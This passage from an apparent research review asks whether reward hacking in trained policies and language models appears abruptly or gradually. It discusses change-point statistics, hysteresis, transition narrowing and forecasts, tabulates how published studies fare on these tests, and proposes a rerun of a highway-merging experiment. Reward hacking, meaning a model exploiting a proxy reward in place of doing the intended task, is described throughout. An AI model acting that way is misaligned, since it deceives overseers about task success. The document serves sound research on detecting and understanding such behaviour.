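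To compare a model with a break and one without, researchers need to account for the extra parameters. As *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) explains, a model with more parameters tends to overfit, so the best fit alone is a poor guide. A common correction is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

Here L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of measurements. The model with the lower BIC is preferred.

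Whether a model comparison favors a break depends on which models it includes. Suppose 20 measurements rise in a nearly straight line, and a researcher compares a model with one constant level to a model with two constant levels separated by a break. Adding the break reduces the sum of squared errors to about a quarter. With normally distributed noise, this lowers the first term of BIC by 20 ln 4, or about 28, while the two extra parameters add only about 6. The comparison therefore strongly favors a break even though the data are almost a straight line.

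This may have affected *The Ignition Index* (2026), which tested 19 checkpoints of a Pythia language model and found a change point at training step 256. Its score, calculated from fitted S-shaped curves, averaged 40 before that step and 66 after it. The reported averages suggest that the change-point algorithm compared constant levels, so a gradual rise could have produced a similar result. The study also attributes some extreme early values to problems with the curve fitting.

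Adding a smooth S-curve to the comparison fixes this problem but creates another. An S-curve can be as steep as needed, so it always fits at least as well as a step, but it has one more parameter, for which BIC adds a penalty of 3 points with 20 measurements. If no measurement falls on the slope, the two fit equally well and the step gets the better BIC score. The step could therefore score better just because the researchers sampled too coarsely.

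Simulations can show how often a procedure makes such mistakes. The climate study *Change point detection in ERA5 ground temperature time series* (2025) generated artificial series with and without a change in slope. BIC mostly distinguished the two, even when the noise was correlated over long periods, and the method dated the change to within 8 years in about 80% of the series that had one. Researchers studying reward hacking could similarly simulate smooth takeovers with their own checkpoint spacing and noise, then count how often the procedure reports a jump.

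A change in slope is also different from a jump. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) fits connected straight lines to learning curves and uses BIC to choose the number of bends. It counts a bend as a transition only if at least two quantities change slope near the same point and a different quantity becomes dominant. Even this rule would accept a gradual rise after a flat stretch.

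### Reversing the pressure

Suppose researchers increase optimization pressure until a policy starts hacking, then lower it again. If the policy returns to honest behavior only at a much lower pressure than the one at which hacking began, the system shows hysteresis, meaning its state depends on its history as well as current conditions. Hysteresis is evidence for two separate stable policies, because a single policy that depends smoothly on pressure would behave the same way at a given pressure whether the pressure was rising or falling.

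*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) gives an exactly solvable example of a training method that rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Agreement is a proxy for correctness, and training can make the model give the same answer every time, even if it is wrong. An exploration term of strength c pulls the model back toward trying all n possible answers equally often, so lowering c increases the pressure to agree.

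In a simplified version, the reward for an answer is the probability that a second sample would match it. If the leading answer has share M and the others are equal, the policy stops changing when

c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M).

These states are stable when M is above one half. An even spread over all answers is stable when c is above 1/n. With 10 answers, both kinds of policy are stable for c between 0.1 and 0.278, and the starting point determines which one the model reaches.

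| Exploration strength c | Leading answer's share, from a collapsed start | Leading answer's share, from a nearly even start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.15 | 84% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 76% | 10% |
| 0.27 | 58% | 10% |
| 0.30 | 10% | 10% |

A researcher who slowly raised c from 0.05 would see the share fall gradually to 50% and then drop to 10%. If the researcher then lowered c, the share would stay at 10% until c reached 0.1 and then jump to 90%.

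Hwang and Hwang tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model answering ten-option questions with a single letter. After correcting for the number of samples per question, they predicted that a collapsed model would recover at c = 0.243. When they raised c slowly, the model recovered at that value or within one evaluation of it in all four seeds. At fixed values of c, it recovered somewhat earlier, perhaps because the questions shared parameters.

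The same work shows that hysteresis depends strongly on the training method. In a small network choosing among 256 ordered actions, dividing the reward advantages by their spread while leaving the exploration term unscaled removed the region with two stable policies. Runs that started from collapsed and spread-out policies then ended in almost the same place at every value of c. The absence of hysteresis in one setup therefore doesn't rule it out in another.

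Hysteresis arises here because the reward depends on the policy, so agreement reinforces itself. With a fixed proxy and a KL penalty, each penalty strength has only one best policy, so full optimization would follow the same curve whether the penalty was being raised or lowered, however steep the curve was. If real training followed different curves, it would be because the network got stuck or wasn't trained for long enough.

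Slow training can easily look like hysteresis. Once a policy hacks in nearly every attempt, training has few honest attempts to reinforce. If researchers then lower the pressure too quickly, the policy will still be hacking below the pressure at which it started, even if it would eventually have stopped at that same pressure. Repeating the sweep more slowly would shrink this lag but not true hysteresis.

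Pollanen's reversal experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. One group of models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, while another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. The second group scored lower on logic in all five seeds, averaging −0.12 compared with +0.29 for the first. But it also trained for twice as many steps, and the study doesn't include a group trained for 400 steps at 0.01. Pollanen also treats a higher β as more pressure, although in the objective behind DPO, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

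*Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) offers a better comparison. It gradually increased a penalty on large weights until networks stopped making useful predictions. Networks trained from scratch at each penalty value failed at a lower value than networks carried over from one value to the next. Near the transition, only some of the networks trained from scratch failed.

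In the closest experiment on reward hacking, Beigi and colleagues switched to the true reward and back. They didn't vary the pressure, so they couldn't compare the points at which hacking fell and returned.

### Whether the transition narrows

In physics, a sharp transition often exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system, and finite systems show a smooth curve that steepens as they grow. Zhao proposes looking for the same pattern in neural networks, using the approximation

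A(λ) ≈ F((λ − λ_c) × s^(1/ν)).

Here A is the measured behavior, s is the size of the system, λ is the condition that researchers vary, and λ_c is its critical value. F is a smooth function with the same shape at every size, and ν determines how fast the transition narrows as the system grows. If ν is 2, a system four times as large has a transition half as wide. Steepness alone wouldn't produce this narrowing, because a steep curve could have the same width at every size.

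The two-behavior formula from earlier can produce a transition that really does narrow. Suppose a hack takes T steps, each of which adds 1 to its proxy advantage and subtracts 1 from its starting log-odds. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the log-odds of hacking are T(1/β − 1), so the hack rate is always 50% at 1/β = 1. The rate rises from 10% to 90% as 1/β goes from 0.78 to 1.22 when T is 10, and from 0.978 to 1.022 when T is 100. Longer tasks can make the transition arbitrarily sharp, even though the hack was available from the start and the formula stays the same.

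If only the proxy advantage grows with T, the transition spans a smaller interval of 1/β, but 1/β still has to rise by the same factor to cross it. Researchers should therefore compare the width of a transition with its location.

A cutoff can also create narrowing. Suppose a model passes an exam if it answers at least half the questions correctly. With 100 questions, its chance of passing goes from 10% to 90% as its accuracy rises by about 13 percentage points. With 10,000 questions, the same change takes a rise of only 1.3 points. The test is therefore informative only with a measure that has no cutoff, and even then narrowing supports a sharp limit but not a new mechanism. None of the reward-hacking studies discussed here ran this test, and Hong and Hong list it as future work.

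### Forecasts made before the transition

A forecast based only on earlier growth should work if hacking has been growing under the same rule all along, and fail if a new mechanism appears partway through training. Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure predicted which planted hack would take off first. *SimHack* forecast onset before training began, and it ranked training setups from early to late onset better than five real runs of each setup did, with a correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67 for the real runs.

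*SimHack*'s update rule stays fixed throughout a simulation and doesn't include a new ability that appears midway. Its accuracy therefore suggests that such an ability isn't needed to explain the timing. But the researchers fitted the rule to complete runs, including their takeovers, so the forecasts don't extrapolate from early growth alone.

Predictability doesn't establish whether a change is gradual or abrupt. Induction heads form abruptly but predictably, and a forecast can fail for reasons other than a jump, as OpenAI's did for calculator hacking.

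### The cases against the tests

In this table, "passed" means the result favored a sudden change, and "failed" means it favored a gradual one. In the last column, "failed" means researchers could predict the change. "Mixed" means the result fits both accounts or that results conflict.

| Case | Finer sampling | Continuous or direct measure | Many seeds | Smooth curve against break | Reversal | Narrowing | Forecast |
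|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, four transitions | Not run | Mixed | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Gao and colleagues, learned reward models | Failed | Failed | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Failed |
| Prime Intellect, planted keyword | Failed | Failed | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| CHERRL, biased judges | Failed | Failed | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
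| *SimHack*, coding loopholes | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Failed |
| Wu and Tang, replaced tests | Not run | Mixed | Mixed | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Beigi and colleagues, incomplete tests | Not run | Failed | Not run | Not run | Mixed | Not run | Failed |
| EleutherAI, rare exploits | Not run | Failed | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Mixed |
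| Schreiber and Goldstein, broad misalignment | Not run | Mixed | Mixed | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Zhao and colleagues, addition and grammar | Not run | Passed | Passed | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Hong and Hong, small language model | Not run | Mixed | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Pollanen, preference training | Failed | Mixed | Mixed | Not run | Mixed | Not run | Not run |
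| Hwang and Hwang, rewarded agreement | Not run | Passed | Not run | Not run | Passed | Not run | Failed |

No reward-hacking experiment in the table has clearly passed a test, so the gaps matter as much as the results. Researchers could fill some of the gaps without new training. *SimHack* recorded every step of 325 runs, and the planned data release would allow finer sampling, a search for clusters and a change-point comparison.

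The cases that look sudden and those that look gradual also differ in what the researchers varied. Pan and colleagues varied network size, while most of the gradual results follow a single policy through training. Both could be right if every network moves gradually toward either merging or stopping during training, but which behavior it ends up with depends sharply on its size. A plot of final policies against network size would then show a jump that isn't visible in any one run.

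The proxy also affects whether there are intermediate policies to find. A learned reward model can give a slightly higher reward for a slightly longer answer. The highway proxy, however, can give a lower reward for waiting and then merging than for either extreme, so training pushes policies away from the middle. The all-or-nothing bonus for a planted keyword makes the rise steep but doesn't remove the intermediate policies.

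Part of the disagreement may come from how each group summarized its data. A single run can make a gradual change look abrupt, and the abrupt case in the 2022 simulations may come from single runs. Averaging many abrupt changes can make them look gradual, and the smoothest curves, those of Gao and colleagues, average over many prompts.

### Rerunning the merging highway

Rerunning the merging highway experiment could combine most of these tests. The rerun would use the original speed proxy and give every network two hidden layers of the same width. Only that width would vary between networks, while the learning rate and training time would stay fixed.

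The first stage would train 10 seeds at each of 12 widths, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 4 to 256 units. The second would train 40 seeds at each of 8 more widths, placed where the share of runs that hack rises from about 20% to 80%, for a total of 440 runs across both stages. At three of the middle widths, the researchers should also train some networks for twice as long, to check whether small networks can learn the hack but need more time.

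Researchers should test each network's final checkpoint, not the one with the highest proxy reward, in 100 rollouts. The main measurement would be the fraction of time the ramp car is stopped. They should also estimate the waiting car's chance of merging at each step and plot it on a logarithmic scale, because this measure has no ceiling set by the end of the simulation. This requires longer rollouts. If the chance is 0.01% per step, 100 rollouts of the usual 270 steps would contain about 3 merges, while 100 rollouts of 2,700 steps would contain about 24. Varying the number of cars on the highway would reveal policies that merge in light traffic and stop in heavy traffic.

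Suppose a run counts as hacking if the car is stopped more than 80% of the time and as honest if it is stopped less than 20% of the time. Three outcomes are possible.

| Outcome | Runs at the middle widths | Share of runs that hack | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp threshold | Two clusters, with fewer than 4 of 40 runs between them | Rises from under 10% to over 90% between neighboring widths | The 2022 claim is right about both behavior and size |
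| Two policies, no sharp threshold | Two clusters, with fewer than 4 of 40 runs between them | Rises gradually over several widths | The behaviors are distinct, but the size at which one curve jumps is partly luck |
| Gradual change | One cluster, with most runs between 20% and 80% | Has no clear meaning, because most runs are neither honest nor hacking | The apparent switch comes from coarse sampling or from the reward |

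Either of the first two outcomes would also require the clusters to appear in the logarithm of the chance of merging. The second outcome seems most likely because Laidlaw and colleagues' five seeds gave such uneven results in the same simulator.

Network size is hard to reverse, so a separate experiment should vary the reward. Researchers would train a large network on a weighted average of the true reward and the speed proxy, raise the proxy's weight in small steps from 0 to 1, and then lower it again. They would then repeat the whole sweep at a quarter of the speed. If the car starts merging again at a much lower weight than the weight at which it stopped, and the gap is just as wide in the slower sweep, that would be strong evidence for two stable policies. If the gap shrinks toward zero in the slower sweep, the network was only slow to relearn how to merge.
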